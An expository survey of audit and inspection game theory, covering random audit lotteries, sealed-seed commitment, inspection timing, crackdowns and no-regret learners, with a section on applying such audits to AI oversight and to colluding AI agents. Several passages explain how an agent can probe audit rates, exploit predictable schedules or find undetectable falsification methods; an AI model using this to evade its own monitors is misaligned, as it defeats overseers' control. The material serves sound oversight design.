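Suppose an inspector visits two of four plants, A, B, C and D, each day. One policy is to toss a coin each morning and visit either A and B or C and D. Every plant then has a 50% chance of a visit, well above the 10% threshold for a routine report. But a manager at C who hears that the inspector is at A knows that nobody is coming to C that day. If the inspector instead picks one of the six possible pairs at random, each plant still has a 50% chance of a visit, and C has a one in three chance when the inspector is at A. That is still above the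 threshold, so a false routine report at C is still not worthwhile.

The usual algorithms tend to produce the first kind of policy. A linear program can often achieve the required rates by mixing only a few schedules, and the fewer the schedules, the more an observer can infer from each sighting. In 2018 Haifeng Xu and co-authors called this the curse of correlation. They proposed choosing the lottery with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is, from all those that give the required coverage. The coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and the choice among six pairs has about 2.6 bits. They proved that finding the highest-entropy lottery is computationally intractable in general, but gave efficient algorithms for some special cases.

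Maximum entropy is a sensible choice for a defender who doesn't know what an agent will be able to see, but it can't remove links between audits that come from fixed capacity. If inspectors make two visits a day among four plants, a visit to one plant always lowers the others' chances. Drawing independently for each plant would remove the link, but would call for four visits on one day in 16. The problem shrinks as the numbers grow. If a regulator picks 100 reports out of 1,000 at random, learning that one report was audited lowers the chance for any other from 10% to 9.9%.

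### Proving that the lottery was fair

All of this requires the agent to believe the published audit rates. It has some reason to doubt them, since a regulator that deters violations is tempted to audit less. A record of past audits is weak evidence that the regulator used a lottery, because a timetable or an official's personal choice could have produced the same number of audits. The regulator needs a way to show that it followed the lottery without revealing the draw too soon.

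Committing to a random audit policy is easy if the draw can wait until the agent has acted. For example, a regulator can wait until the filing period closes and then publicly draw the reports to audit. A manager preparing a report can't learn the result early because the draw hasn't happened yet. In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to choose municipalities for anti-corruption audits by public lottery, and election officials in Colorado roll ten-sided dice in public to select which ballots to check.

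When the overseer has to choose its audits in advance or as actions happen, it can use a sealed value. Cryptographers have a tool for this called a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Working back from the fingerprint to an unpredictable text is practically impossible, and so is finding a second text with the same fingerprint. The regulator could proceed as follows:

1. Before the year starts, it picks a long random number, the seed, and publishes the seed's fingerprint.
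2. It waits for a public random number that it doesn't control, such as the result of a national lottery on a date named in advance.
3. For each report, it hashes the seed, the public number and the report's serial number together, and reads the result as a number between 0 and 1. It audits a routine report if this number is below 0.073 and a major one if it is below 0.227.
4. At the end of the year it publishes the seed. Anyone can then check the fingerprint and recompute every draw.

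The manager can't predict an audit without the seed, and the regulator can't change the seed after publishing its fingerprint. The public number prevents the regulator from trying out many seeds and keeping one that spares a favoured plant. A regulator that dislikes the draws might still refuse to publish the seed, so the rules have to treat a refusal as a breach.

The recomputed draws show which reports the regulator should have audited, but not whether it read them carefully. Publishing the seed also reveals which past reports were selected for audit. If the draws were independent and the rates known, this list doesn't help predict the next audit. But a manager who finds an undetected false report on it learns that an audit can miss that kind of falsification. An overseer whose audits are imperfect may therefore prefer to disclose the seed only to an outside body.

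### Looking before auditing

A regulator can cover more targets with the same budget if it can take a first look that uses less of the budget than a full audit. In the two-stage game of Liu and Shen, the regulator investigates some targets for clues and then decides which to audit in full. Dishonest targets are more likely to produce a clue, but honest ones sometimes do too. Liu and Shen prove that, when the decision for each target depends only on that target's own clue, the regulator loses nothing by auditing every target where it finds one.

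Suppose a quick look at every major report flags 20% of the false ones and 2% of the honest ones. To give a false report a 25% chance of an audit, the regulator audits everything flagged and 6.25% of the rest. It then audits 8.1% of honest major reports instead of 25%. Adding audits of 10% of routine reports brings the total to 0.18 audits a week when the manager is honest. The regulator can deter both kinds of false report and stay within its budget of 0.3, as long as the quick looks fit in the rest of the budget.

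Liu and Shen tested the idea in simulations with up to 50 targets and randomly generated payoffs. The overseer gained most when investigations were accurate and required few resources, and the first stage saved more audit resources than it used. The simulated attacker knew the overseer's strategy but could not control the clues.

A real agent may have some control over the clues it leaves, so it again has something to probe for. Most ways of falsifying a major report might leave clues while one leaves none. A manager who found the clue-free method would face an audit rate of 6.25% and could expect to make 2.25 each time. The manager could then learn from an escape even under a published lottery, because the same method would presumably work again. Auditing some unflagged reports limits the damage, because the manager would face no audits at all if the regulator relied on flags alone.

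*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) recommends a similar mixture for groups of AI agents that might collude. Auditors would run some audits when monitoring crosses a threshold and others on a random sample, so that agents can't learn to behave well only when they expect scrutiny. The paper adds that random audits make it harder for colluding agents to keep their coordination stable.

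### Proposals for overseeing AI

Kim and colleagues propose using Stackelberg security games at three stages of an AI system's life, the first of which is training. Developers often tune language models on human judgements about which of two answers is better, and a dishonest annotator can corrupt these judgements. According to research that Kim and colleagues cite, corrupting 1–5% of the data is enough to shift a model's answers noticeably. The developer would commit to a randomised policy for rechecking annotators' work, concentrating on the data that most influences the model.

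The second stage is evaluation before release, when a developer must divide a limited number of human and AI reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law. Errors may be more common in coding and more harmful in medicine, so these two fields resemble the routine and major reports. In the third stage, deployment, the developer decides which of several models should handle which tasks. An attack at this stage can be a malicious prompt or a failure on a task given to a weaker model.

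The threats in these proposals come mostly from people or from chance. Kim and colleagues focus on the humans and institutions around the AI model, and deliberately avoid treating the model itself as the strategic player. A model that breaks rules and watches for consequences would fit the role of the agent just as well, but they don't develop that case.

They concede that annotators won't see the whole auditing policy, but they consider it cautious to assume a well-informed attacker. They argue that a policy that works when partly leaked will probably work in milder conditions. This reasoning is sound for zero-sum games, where an attacker's ignorance can't hurt the defender. It can fail in other games, as Blum and colleagues' counterexample shows, and auditing may not be zero-sum, because the harm from a corrupted model need not equal the annotator's gain.

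Estimating the payoffs is a bigger difficulty. A regulator can estimate what a plant saves by understating its emissions, but it is much harder to measure how much harm one corrupted judgement does to a model. Even small errors in these estimates can weaken deterrence. If the plant's regulator believed that a false major report gained the manager 2 when it actually gained 3, it would put the threshold at 18% and conclude that 0.3 audits a week could deter all false reports. It might then audit 11% of routine reports and 19% of major ones, and the manager would gain about 0.7 on average from each false major report.

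Kim and colleagues list several more open problems. Annotators may collude, and human and AI reviewers make different kinds of mistakes. Multi-step tasks don't divide neatly into targets. The payoffs also shift as models and attackers adapt, so a developer would have to learn them while relying on the policy. The paper sets out a research agenda and reports no experiments. Kim and colleagues expect that deployment in particular will need games with many stages, whereas the standard security game ends after one attack.

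## Fixed dates or constant risk

A published audit rate doesn't specify when the audits happen. With the ten-sided die, every report gets its own roll, so there are no dates to choose. But a factory inspector checks something that goes on all year, so somebody has to choose when to visit.

Suppose the plant also has a smoke filter. Switching it off for a month saves the manager $1,000. If an inspector visits during that month, the manager loses $19,000 instead, so the deterrence threshold is a 5% chance of a visit each month. The regulator can make one visit a year on average. It could visit exactly every 12 months, or pick a random date between 9 and 15 months after the last visit. Or it could use a *constant hazard*, under which the chance of a visit in the next moment doesn't depend on the time since the last one.

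Waiting times under a constant hazard follow an exponential distribution. If visits come at rate m, the chance of going a time t without one is e^(−mt). For a manager who has already waited a time s, the chance of waiting a further t is e^(−m(s+t)) / e^(−ms) = e^(−mt), so the time already waited makes no difference. A regulator can approximate this by rolling a twelve-sided die every month and visiting when it shows a one.

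The table gives the chance of a visit in the next month.

| Timing rule | Just after a visit | 6 months later | 9 months later | 11 months later | 14 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every 12 months | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | Cannot happen |
| Once every 9 to 15 months | 0% | 0% | 17% | 25% | 100% |
| Constant hazard, one a year | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

Under the fixed cycle, the manager switches the filter off for 11 months out of 12 and earns 11 at no risk. The window is only slightly better. The manager leaves the filter off for the nine safe months after each visit, then turns it on until the inspector comes, usually about three months later. The window has the same weakness as the quota of one audit in ten. Under the constant hazard, a month without the filter loses the manager about 0.6 on average, whichever month it is, so the filter stays on. All three rules require one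 visit a year. US nursing homes appear to follow the manager's reasoning. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi find in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* that the homes slacken after an inspection and increase their effort as the next one approaches.

The drawback of a constant hazard is that the gaps between audits are very uneven. With an average of 12 months, about 8% of gaps last less than a month and 14% last more than two years. Auditors who return after three weeks seldom find anything new, and many problems can develop in two years.

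### Inspecting to deter and inspecting to learn

In the filter example, an inspection can only catch what a site is doing wrong that day. Many inspections also show how the site has been run over the past months, which the overseer may want to know for its own sake. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, built a model with both features.

In the model, a firm's quality is either high or low. Shocks arrive at an average rate λ, and after each one quality is high with a probability equal to the firm's effort at that moment. Outsiders can't see the effort. Between inspections, they can only use the last result and the time since then to estimate the probability that quality is high. This estimate is the firm's reputation. The firm earns income in proportion to its reputation and pays no fines. An inspection costs the regulator a fixed sum and makes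 the true quality public, so the firm's reputation jumps to 1 or 0. The regulator commits to a policy for timing inspections and wants full effort at all times.

Outsiders can't see effort, so it is rewarded only through the next inspection. Let T be the time until then, r the discount rate, k the cost of effort and λ the rate at which shocks arrive. Varas and colleagues show that full effort is worthwhile if the expected value of e^(−(r+λ)T) is always at least k(r+λ)/λ. The sum r+λ includes r because later income is worth less, and λ because another shock may undo today's effort before the inspector sees the result.

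If the discount rate is 10% a year, shocks arrive once a year on average and k = 0.2, the expected value must be at least 0.22. With fixed dates, the regulator can leave at most 1.38 years between inspections. With a constant hazard, it needs one every 3.2 years on average, which is 57% fewer inspections. Fixed dates require more inspections because the incentive is just sufficient right after an inspection and then grows until, the day before the next one, it is more than four times as strong as it needs to be. A constant hazard keeps the incentive at 0.22 throughout.

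So a regulator that only wants effort should inspect at a constant hazard. But a regulator may also use what it finds, for example to help parents choose between schools, and random visits are a poor way to gather information. Suppose that full effort gives an even chance of high quality after each shock. A month after a good result, the regulator is still 96% sure that quality is high, so it would learn very little from another visit. After a year it is only 68% sure. If incentives were no concern, the best policy would be to visit on a fixed date, chosen so that the regulator has by then become uncertain enough to justify the cost.

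When both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues prove that the best policy is either a fixed date or a mixture that starts with a quiet spell, during which the regulator never inspects. When the spell ends, the regulator may inspect immediately. Otherwise, the hazard of inspection is constant from then on. In one of their examples, with costlier effort and quality that varies continuously, the quiet spell lasts 0.16 years, or about two months. The firm then faces a 24% chance of an immediate inspection, followed by a constant hazard of 1.34 a year. The average gap between inspections is nearly nine months, almost as long as under a purely random policy, while fixed dates could be at most six and a half months apart.

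A regulator with many firms can run this policy with two lists. Firms it has just inspected go on the first list and stay there for the quiet spell. When the spell ends, it inspects 24% of them and moves the rest to the second list, from which it picks firms to inspect at random, regardless of how long they have been there.

The manager with the filter would switch it off for the whole quiet spell, but in this model the firm keeps working. Quality persists, so neglect in the first two months may still show up when the inspector comes. The faster the traces of neglect disappear, the weaker the case for a quiet spell.

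Fixed dates work best when inspections are cheap, because the regulator would then inspect often enough just for the information to keep the firm putting in effort. Random inspection works best when inspections or effort are expensive. Varas and colleagues see a rough match with practice, since US restaurants get random hygiene inspections while aircraft must be inspected every 12 months. The match is only rough because complaints often trigger restaurant inspections, and the main model leaves out such outside news.

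### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The advantage of random timing also depends on the agent's task. *Relational enforcement* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2024) notes in its survey of earlier results that, if the overseer can commit, random inspections give better incentives when the agent must avoid a breakdown, while fixed dates give better incentives when it must achieve a breakthrough. This is because of how the agent weighs an early punishment against a late one.

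Suppose a bank earns 0.1 a year if it manages its risks properly and 2 a year if it neglects them. Neglect leads to default at a rate of 0.9 a year, which ends the business. An inspection reveals any past neglect, and the regulator then closes the bank. With a discount rate of 10%, a neglectful bank gives closure at time t a weight of e^(−t), because it may well have failed by then. A certain inspection in a year has a weight of 0.37, while an even chance of an inspection now or in two years has the same average date but a weight of 0.57. The neglectful bank therefore acts as if it dislikes risk in the timing of its punishment. The regulator's costs hardly change, because a well-run bank will still be there in two years. The regulator's weight for a visit at time t is e^(−0.1t), or 0.90 for the certain date and 0.91 for the gamble.

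For a researcher on a grant, the weights are reversed. Suppose the grant pays 1 a year until the project succeeds, which happens at a rate of 0.9 a year if the researcher works and never if they idle. An idle researcher keeps the grant, so they expect to be there for any inspection and gain or lose little from uncertainty about its date. But the funder expects the researcher to work, so the project will often finish before a late visit is needed. An early visit can't be avoided this way, so the gamble raises the funder's expected cost from 0.37 to 0.57 times the cost of a visit.

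In these examples, the regulator would have to inspect the bank every 8.3 months on fixed dates, but only once a year on average at a constant hazard. The funder would need a fixed visit about every 12.6 months, which amounts to 0.54 visits per project after discounting. The lowest constant hazard that keeps the researcher working would require 0.90.

A constant hazard is the most spread-out inspection timing that never lets the bank know it is safe. The regulator could spread the timing further by inspecting either at once or years later, but a bank that escaped the early date would know it was safe and could neglect its risks from then on.

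If misconduct neither shortens nor prolongs the relationship, fixed and random dates cost the same in this setting. Varas and colleagues reach a different answer because, in their model, a firm that has neglected its quality may recover before a visit, so a distant fixed date is a weak threat. Here, inspectors can still see a single lapse however late they visit. If inspections can miss past misconduct, a second inspection soon after the first is unlikely to find anything new. That favours spacing inspections out, and a period without them can again be worthwhile, even for the bank.

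### An overseer that can skip inspections

These results assume that the overseer commits to an inspection plan in advance. Without that commitment, it may see no reason to pay for an inspection when one is due. In the model of Achim and Knoepfle, the agent works to stay in compliance, sometimes fails anyway, and reports each failure to the overseer. If the reports are honest, an inspection reveals nothing new. The overseer inspects only to show that it is still watching, because the agent would stop working to comply if it believed otherwise.

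If the date is fixed, the agent notices a missed inspection immediately, but if it is random, the agent can't tell a missed inspection from a long wait, so the overseer can keep putting the inspection off. An overseer that is meant to choose at random between March and June will do so only if both dates leave it equally well off overall, so waiting until June must bring some later disadvantage that cancels the benefit of the delay. But then the overseer would do just as well by always inspecting in March. Achim and Knoepfle prove that an overseer in this position can't gain anything from randomizing.

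The inspector does best to inspect on a fixed cycle as long as the agent reports compliance. An agent who admits a breach pays a fine and faces no inspections until the breach is repaired. The fine is small for a breach soon after an inspection and grows as the next one approaches. Otherwise the agent would hide the breach and hope to repair it before the next inspection.

Fixed cycles can be expensive. Suppose that shocks arrive once a year on average and that full effort gives an even chance of compliance after each. Effort costs 0.1 a year, the worst possible penalty is 5, and the discount rate is 10%. Their formulas then require the overseer to inspect after every 1.65 years of unbroken compliance. If the overseer could commit to a constant hazard, one inspection per 12.7 years of compliance, on average, would be enough, and its expected costs would fall by more than three-quarters.

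Achim and Knoepfle suggest two ways to get some of this saving. One is to separate the body that schedules inspections from the body that pays for them. In German banking supervision, the European Central Bank or the federal regulator BaFin schedules the audits and the Bundesbank carries them out. The other is for a regulator with many firms to inspect a fixed number each month and publish the results. Each firm still can't predict its own date, but everyone can see if the total drops. The sealed lottery described in the last section would also expose a skipped visit, but only after the regulator had published the seed.

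Neither large numbers nor public totals help much in an industry of one or two firms. *Relational Enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021), an earlier version of the paper, gives the example of Boeing, which by 2018 was certifying nearly all of its own work for the US Federal Aviation Administration. In 2020, the board that oversees US auditors announced that it would choose more of its inspections at random. Wagner and Knoepfle worry that this, combined with weaker reporting standards, could make it harder to tell whether the board was doing its job. They also differ from Varas and colleagues on annual aircraft inspections. Varas and colleagues attribute these to the value of the safety information, while Wagner and Knoepfle add that fixed dates let airlines and the public see that the regulator has turned up. Both explanations fit the practice, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

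Inspections can be random even without commitment. In *The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships*, Achim and Knoepfle (2025) remove the fines and self-reports, so the overseer inspects only to get information. Their example is a donor deciding whether to keep sending aid to a government that may be letting corruption grow. After each inspection, the donor stops inspecting for a while. If the result was good, the government slackens and the donor's trust declines until the donor starts to inspect at a constant hazard. If the result was bad, the donor stops paying. The relationship may then end, or the government may make a full effort until an inspection on a predictable date restores the aid. Random inspection in this model comes with partial effort, whereas the fixed cycles in the 2024 paper secure full effort.

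### An opponent that knows the last move

Computer security has a similar timing problem. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) describes a game in which a defender and an attacker compete for control of a resource such as a password or a server. Either can take control at any moment by making a move, as when the defender resets the password or the attacker steals it again, but each move takes effort. Neither can see who is in control until they move. Each wants to hold the resource for as much of the time as possible while putting little effort into moves.

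Suppose the defender resets a password every 30 days, and an attacker who breaks in learns when the last reset took place. The attacker can then return just after each reset and hold the account almost all the time. If the defender instead resets at random, with the same chance at every moment and an average of once every 30 days, the date of the last reset doesn't help predict the next. Van Dijk and colleagues prove that the attacker's best reply is then to break in at regular intervals and ignore what it learns. An attacker who does so every 30 days holds the account 63% of the time.

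In their experiments, the defender did even better by waiting a fixed period after each move before starting the random clock. This resembles the quiet spell of Varas and colleagues and helps for a similar reason, since a second reset straight after the first achieves little.

If neither player learns anything during the game, the best timing rule is instead to move at fixed intervals from a random starting point. This beats every other rule that draws the gaps between moves independently from one distribution with the same average. A fixed timetable works well as long as it stays secret. Under silent audits, an agent who never breaks the rules would not discover the timetable, but a single sanction would reveal one of its dates.

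### When the agent doesn't know the hazard

As with the ten-sided die, an agent facing a constant risk of inspection can learn from quiet periods unless it already knows the rule. The results on inspection timing assume that agents know the overseer's timing policy, or can work it out from the overseer's incentives, so they have nothing to learn about it.

Suppose the manager sees every visit and thinks the regulator is equally likely to come once a year or once every four years on average. At first, the manager expects 0.63 visits a year. A year without a visit is more than twice as likely under the slower rate, so after such a year the probability of the faster rate falls from 50% to 32%. The manager now expects 0.49 visits a year, even though the risk of a visit has been constant throughout.

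## Audit rates that change over time

Most of the policies described so far keep the audit rate steady and randomize only which cases are audited. Real enforcement often comes in bursts. Police crack down on speeding for a few days and then leave, and regulators concentrate on one industry before moving to the next. An overseer with a small budget can have a good reason to audit in bursts, though it has little to do with being unpredictable.

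### Too few audits to go round

Suppose the plant's regulator loses half its staff and can audit only 50 of the 1,000 reports. The deterrence threshold is still 10%. If the regulator spreads its audits evenly, the rate is 5%, the manager expects to gain $500 from each false report, and all 1,000 reports are false. If the regulator instead announces that it will audit 10% of the reports filed from January to June and none of the others, the manager files 500 honest reports and 500 false ones. The manager expects to gain $500,000 either way, but the second schedule halves the number of false reports.

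The gain depends on the announcement. If the regulator didn't say which half was which, the manager would assume a 5% rate for every report and falsify them all. The announcement also reduces detections from about 50 to none, so a regulator judged by the number of detections has a reason to choose the worse policy.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses speeding as a metaphor for school exams. If learning takes students a lot of effort, a test that might cover anything gives them too little reason to study any one topic, so the school does better to announce exactly what the test will cover.

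*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) works out the best policy for police who want to minimise crime. In its opening example, the police can check 50 of 100 citizens. Half of the citizens never offend, and the other half offend unless they are certain to be caught. The police can't tell the two groups apart. If they check people at random, no one is certain to be caught, so 50 people offend. If they check the 50 citizens with brown eyes and none of the 50 with blue eyes, only 25 people offend, even though eye colour has nothing to do with crime.

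They prove that the police never need more than two groups, however much citizens differ. The less watched group may still need some checks, which Lazear's scheme rules out. Suppose half of the 1,000 reports come from plants with a threshold of 2% and half from plants with a threshold of 20%, and the regulator doesn't know which are which. Auditing all the reports at a rate of 5% leaves 500 false reports. Auditing 250 reports at a rate of 20% and ignoring the rest leaves 750. The best policy is to audit 167 reports at 20% and the other 833 at 2%, which uses the same 50 audits and leaves about 417.

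Crackdowns help here because raising the audit rate from 2% to 5% deters no one else, so the regulator can use the extra audits better elsewhere. They don't help when the first audits deter the most. With only 20 audits, the regulator should give every report a 2% chance of being audited, which deters half of the false reports.

The theory also assumes that people can't move between the groups. That holds for groups defined by eye colour, but a manager may be able to delay the false figures from June to July, and then the crackdown deters nothing. Dividing the reports by plant would be harder to get around than dividing them by date. The rate also doesn't need to change over time. Eeckhout and colleagues point out that the police could watch the same stretch of road for ever, and think that real police rotate their crackdowns to spread the burden fairly.

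"A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns" tests its theory with data from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003. The police there announced radar controls on a section of motorway during a six-hour period, but they hid the machine and didn't say which direction it would cover. Drivers therefore knew that the rate had risen, but not whether they would be monitored. The chance that police were monitoring a driver rose from 1–2% to 20–24%. On the two main motorways, speeding fell by 5–16% after allowing for traffic and other conditions. On one of them, the share of vehicles speeding fell from 5.0% to 4.6%, which is a small response to such a large change in risk.

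The theory predicts that police with more resources will announce more crackdowns without making each one more intense. Between 2000 and 2002, the number of tickets the police could issue more than doubled, and announced crackdowns rose from 66 to 337 a year. On one motorway, the chance of monitoring during an announced crackdown stayed near 25%, as predicted. The theory also predicts no change in the chance at other times, but it rose from about 1% to 2.4%.

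### The echo of a conviction

A crackdown can keep people cautious after it ends. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman called this effect *residual deterrence* and called its gradual disappearance *deterrence decay*. One explanation is that offenders are slow to notice that the police have gone. *Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2017) offers another explanation that doesn't depend on anyone making a mistake.

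Their regulator can't commit to a policy and meets a new firm each period. As in the basic inspection game, it pays k for each audit and earns r from each conviction. It also pays a start-up cost S whenever it begins auditing after a pause, for example to hire specialists or study an industry. Firms see past convictions but not audits that catch nobody.

A conviction affects later firms only if the regulator has to pay a start-up cost to begin auditing. In that case, firms that see a conviction know that the regulator was auditing a moment ago and can continue without paying it again, so they offend less for several periods. The regulator may stop auditing right after the conviction, and firms become less sure that it is still active as time passes without another one. Their belief falls slowly because few firms are offending, so convictions would be rare even if the regulator were still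 auditing. Offending eventually returns to its baseline, and a regulator that has stopped then starts auditing again with some probability.

The baseline offending rate is (k + (1 − δ)S)/(r − δS), where S is the start-up cost and δ is the weight the regulator gives to the next period relative to this one. With k = 1 and r = 50 as before, S = 10 and δ = 0.99, the baseline is 2.7%, compared with 2% if starting were free. A higher start-up cost lengthens the cautious period after a conviction but also raises the baseline. If the regulator audits frequently enough, the higher baseline outweighs the longer cautious period, and average offending rises. Long residual deterrence may therefore indicate that the regulator is slow to start.

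Publishing every audit would increase offending in this example. Firms would know when the regulator had paused, and it would pay the start-up cost again only if offending reached (1 + 10)/50, or 22%. If every firm's threshold is close to 10%, the regulator is inactive nine periods in ten and about 20% of firms offend on average, compared with at most 2.7% when firms see only convictions. Dilmé and Garrett prove that publishing audits raises average offending whenever audits are frequent enough, though at lower frequencies it can raise or lower it. Publicity helps the police in a crackdown because they are committed to the rates they announce, whereas publishing audits here would only reveal that the regulator had stopped.

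Each firm in the model acts only once, so it cannot use what it learns from testing the audit rate. Dilmé and Garrett add that if the audit rate changed at random, regardless of what firms did, offenders would after a while be willing to test it.

### An overseer that learns from its audits

An overseer may also learn from audits. Cities, online platforms and financial regulators increasingly use records of past violations to decide where to monitor next, but they collect those records mainly through monitoring. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026) study an overseer in this position in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*.

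In their model, risk switches between a high state and a low one that the overseer can't see. The high state might be a period when an accounting loophole is open. Let p be the probability that the overseer gives to the high state. The loophole opens at rate a and closes at rate b. While it is open, violations occur at rate v, and there are none while it is closed. The overseer chooses a monitoring intensity y between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that it catches a violation. A catch proves that the loophole is open, so p jumps to 1. Between catches, p changes at the rate

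a(1 − p) − bp − vyp(1 − p).

The first term is the chance that a closed loophole has opened, and the second is the chance that an open one has closed. The third is what the overseer learns from catching nobody. It is zero when y is zero, because the overseer learns nothing from finding no violations without monitoring. In that case, p drifts towards a/(a + b), the long-run share of time that the loophole is open.

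Che and colleagues compare three policies:

- A static policy ignores the data and acts on the long-run average risk.
- A myopic policy updates p correctly and monitors whenever the expected harm at that moment exceeds the cost.
- The optimal policy also counts the value of what monitoring will teach the overseer.

Suppose the loophole alternates between open and closed, with each period lasting a year on average. While it is open, plants file four false reports a year. Each undetected false report adds 1 to the regulator's loss, and monitoring at full intensity adds 1.5 a year. Without monitoring, the loss would average 2 a year. The table gives the results for a regulator patient enough to care only about its long-run average loss.

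| Policy | Monitors fully until p falls to | Intensity at that point | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | Never eases off | 100% | 1.50 |
| Myopic | 37.5% | 27% | 1.50 |
| Optimal | 29% | 52% | 1.42 |

The myopic policy gains nothing from its data. At p = 37.5%, the expected harm from not monitoring is 0.375 × 4, or 1.5 a year, which equals the cost of monitoring. The regulator would save money by stopping only if p fell lower. But p falls below its long-run average only while the regulator is monitoring, so when p reaches 37.5%, the regulator reduces monitoring just enough to hold it there. Above 37.5%, the regulator does what the static policy does, and at 37.5%, monitoring and not monitoring cost the same.

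This equality holds only if monitoring is the sole source of information. If whistleblowers or victims report enough violations, p can fall below the cutoff without any monitoring, and then the myopic policy does better than the static one.

The optimal policy keeps monitoring when p is between 29% and 37.5%, even though each hour of monitoring costs more than the harm it prevents on average. This is worthwhile because the regulator learns from a catch that it should return to full monitoring. At 29%, the policy still monitors about half the time, since the loophole could reopen at any moment.

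### Curiosity as a substitute for commitment

So far the number of violations has been fixed. Suppose instead that managers choose whether to violate the rules. While the loophole is open, four different managers a year each get one opportunity, and each takes it only if the expected risk of detection is at most 10%. Managers can't see what the regulator has caught, and the regulator can't commit to a policy.

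Under the static policy, managers take 75% of their opportunities, which leaves the regulator indifferent about monitoring. Under the myopic policy, they take 77%. The regulator's loss is 1.5 a year in both cases. Under the optimal policy, managers take 60%, and the loss falls to about 1.19.

Managers offend less under the optimal policy because they know the regulator wants to learn. If they took 77% of their opportunities to offend, a regulator that valued information would monitor more than a myopic one, and violations would no longer be worthwhile. So managers cut back until the regulator's extra monitoring has fallen enough to make them indifferent again between offending and complying. Che and colleagues describe the regulator's wish to learn as a commitment device that arises by itself.

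Curiosity is a weak substitute for commitment. A regulator that could bind itself to monitor at just over 10% intensity would deter every violation and spend about 0.15 a year. Curiosity closes less than a quarter of the gap between 1.5 and 0.15.

They also argue that curiosity restores Becker's result that higher penalties reduce offending, which fails in the static game. If a higher penalty lowers the deterrence threshold from 30% to 10%, the violation rate in the static game stays at 75%, while the rate under the optimal policy falls from about 63% to 60%. They say the rate under the myopic policy doesn't change either, but their equilibrium condition implies that it falls from about 82% to 77%. The regulator's loss under the myopic policy does stay the same.

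The regulator loses the whole benefit if managers see the same record of detections, because they can then work out p and adjust to it. Just after a catch, when p is 1, they take 37.5% of their opportunities. They take 75% when p has fallen to 50%, and all of them when it has fallen to 37.5%. The expected harm is exactly 1.5 a year at each of these points, so monitoring never lowers the regulator's total cost. Knowing p therefore no longer helps the regulator, and all three policies cost 1.5 a year.

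The proof covers equilibria in which the monitoring intensity jumps at only finitely many values of p, which excludes few cases of practical interest. The result means that an overseer that relies on its private data stands to lose a lot if its audit record leaks. An overseer committed to independent draws at a known rate above the threshold does not need to keep its record secret.

### Agents that learn by rule of thumb

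The managers in these models know the equilibrium and calculate their best reply. Many real agents and computer programs follow a simpler learning rule. A *no-regret learner* earns an average payoff that, over a long enough time, is nearly as good as if it had repeated the best single action throughout. A manager who files thousands of reports meets this standard by ending up almost as well off as if they had always complied or always violated, whichever would have been better.

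In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) proved that, under mild conditions, a leader facing such an agent can always secure almost the payoff it would get from a public commitment, even if it announces nothing. The leader plays its best commitment policy, adjusted slightly so that the agent strictly prefers the action the leader wants.

For the plant's regulator, this means auditing at 11% instead of 10%. The manager then loses 0.1 on average from each false report. If the manager's total regret is R, the manager can make at most about 10R false reports. For a no-regret learner, R becomes negligible compared with the number of reports. A wider margin reduces the number of false reports but requires more audits.

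Changing the audit rate over time doesn't always save audits, even when the leader knows the agent's learning rule. Suppose the manager chooses whichever action would have paid more in total over the whole record, and the regulator audits 20% of the first 500 reports and none of the last 500. Falsifying would have lost 1 per report in the first half and gained 1 per report in the second, so its total stays below zero until the last report. The manager therefore complies throughout, but the regulator has used 100 audits, as many as a steady 10% would have needed. If the manager notices the change, the regulator also faces 500 false reports.

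The failure to save any audits follows from a general result. Deng and colleagues prove that when the agent has only two actions, such as complying and violating, the leader cannot do better in the long run than by making the best commitment. The same holds in games where one side's gain is always the other's loss.

When the agent has three actions, the leader can do better with a changing plan than with a fixed one. In one example, the leader chooses Top or Bottom and the agent chooses Left, Middle or Right. Each cell gives the leader's payoff and then the agent's.

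| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, slightly above 0 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The best commitment earns the leader 0. The leader wants the agent to choose Right while the leader plays Bottom, but the agent switches to Middle if the leader plays Bottom more than half the time. The leader can earn close to 1 per round over the whole game by playing Top for the first half and Bottom for the second. During the first half, the agent settles on Left, while Middle builds up a large hypothetical loss. In the second half, Left quickly falls behind. Middle is now the best choice, but it needs the rest of the game to recover from its earlier loss, so the agent spends most of the second half on Right.

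This works against *mean-based* learners, which favour the action with the best total so far. Several standard algorithms are mean-based, including multiplicative weights, which gradually shifts towards actions that have done well. The strategy fails against *no-swap-regret* learners, which do nearly as well as if they had replaced any given action with the best alternative in every round they played it. An agent that played Right through the second half would fail this test, because Middle would have earned it 1 more in each of those rounds. Deng and colleagues prove that a leader can't beat the commitment payoff against a no-swap-regret learner. A known method converts ordinary no-regret algorithms into no-swap-regret ones, so an agent can use one to keep the leader from exceeding that payoff.

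Stronger learners can also make the overseer's task easier. An overseer that doesn't know an agent's payoffs has to find its own best commitment by trial and error. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a game in which the number of rounds this takes grows polynomially with the number of actions if the agent is a no-swap-regret learner, but exponentially if it is a mean-based one.

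The leader's guarantee weakens when several agents learn at once. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example where a leader facing two no-regret learners earns less than it would by committing against agents who play a Nash equilibrium. The leader can still secure the payoff it would get if the agents played a correlated equilibrium, in which each agent receives a suggested action based on a shared signal, and none gains by ignoring it. An overseer that audits many interacting agents should therefore plan for more coordination between them than the one-agent theory allows.

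### Visible and hidden change

The plant example separates the effect of changing the rate from the effect of hiding it. The regulator divides the reports into two equal groups and audits only one, at twice the average rate. The table gives the share of reports that the manager falsifies.

| Policy | Average rate 5% | Average rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Steady, known rate | All | None |
| Two rates, announced | Half | Half |
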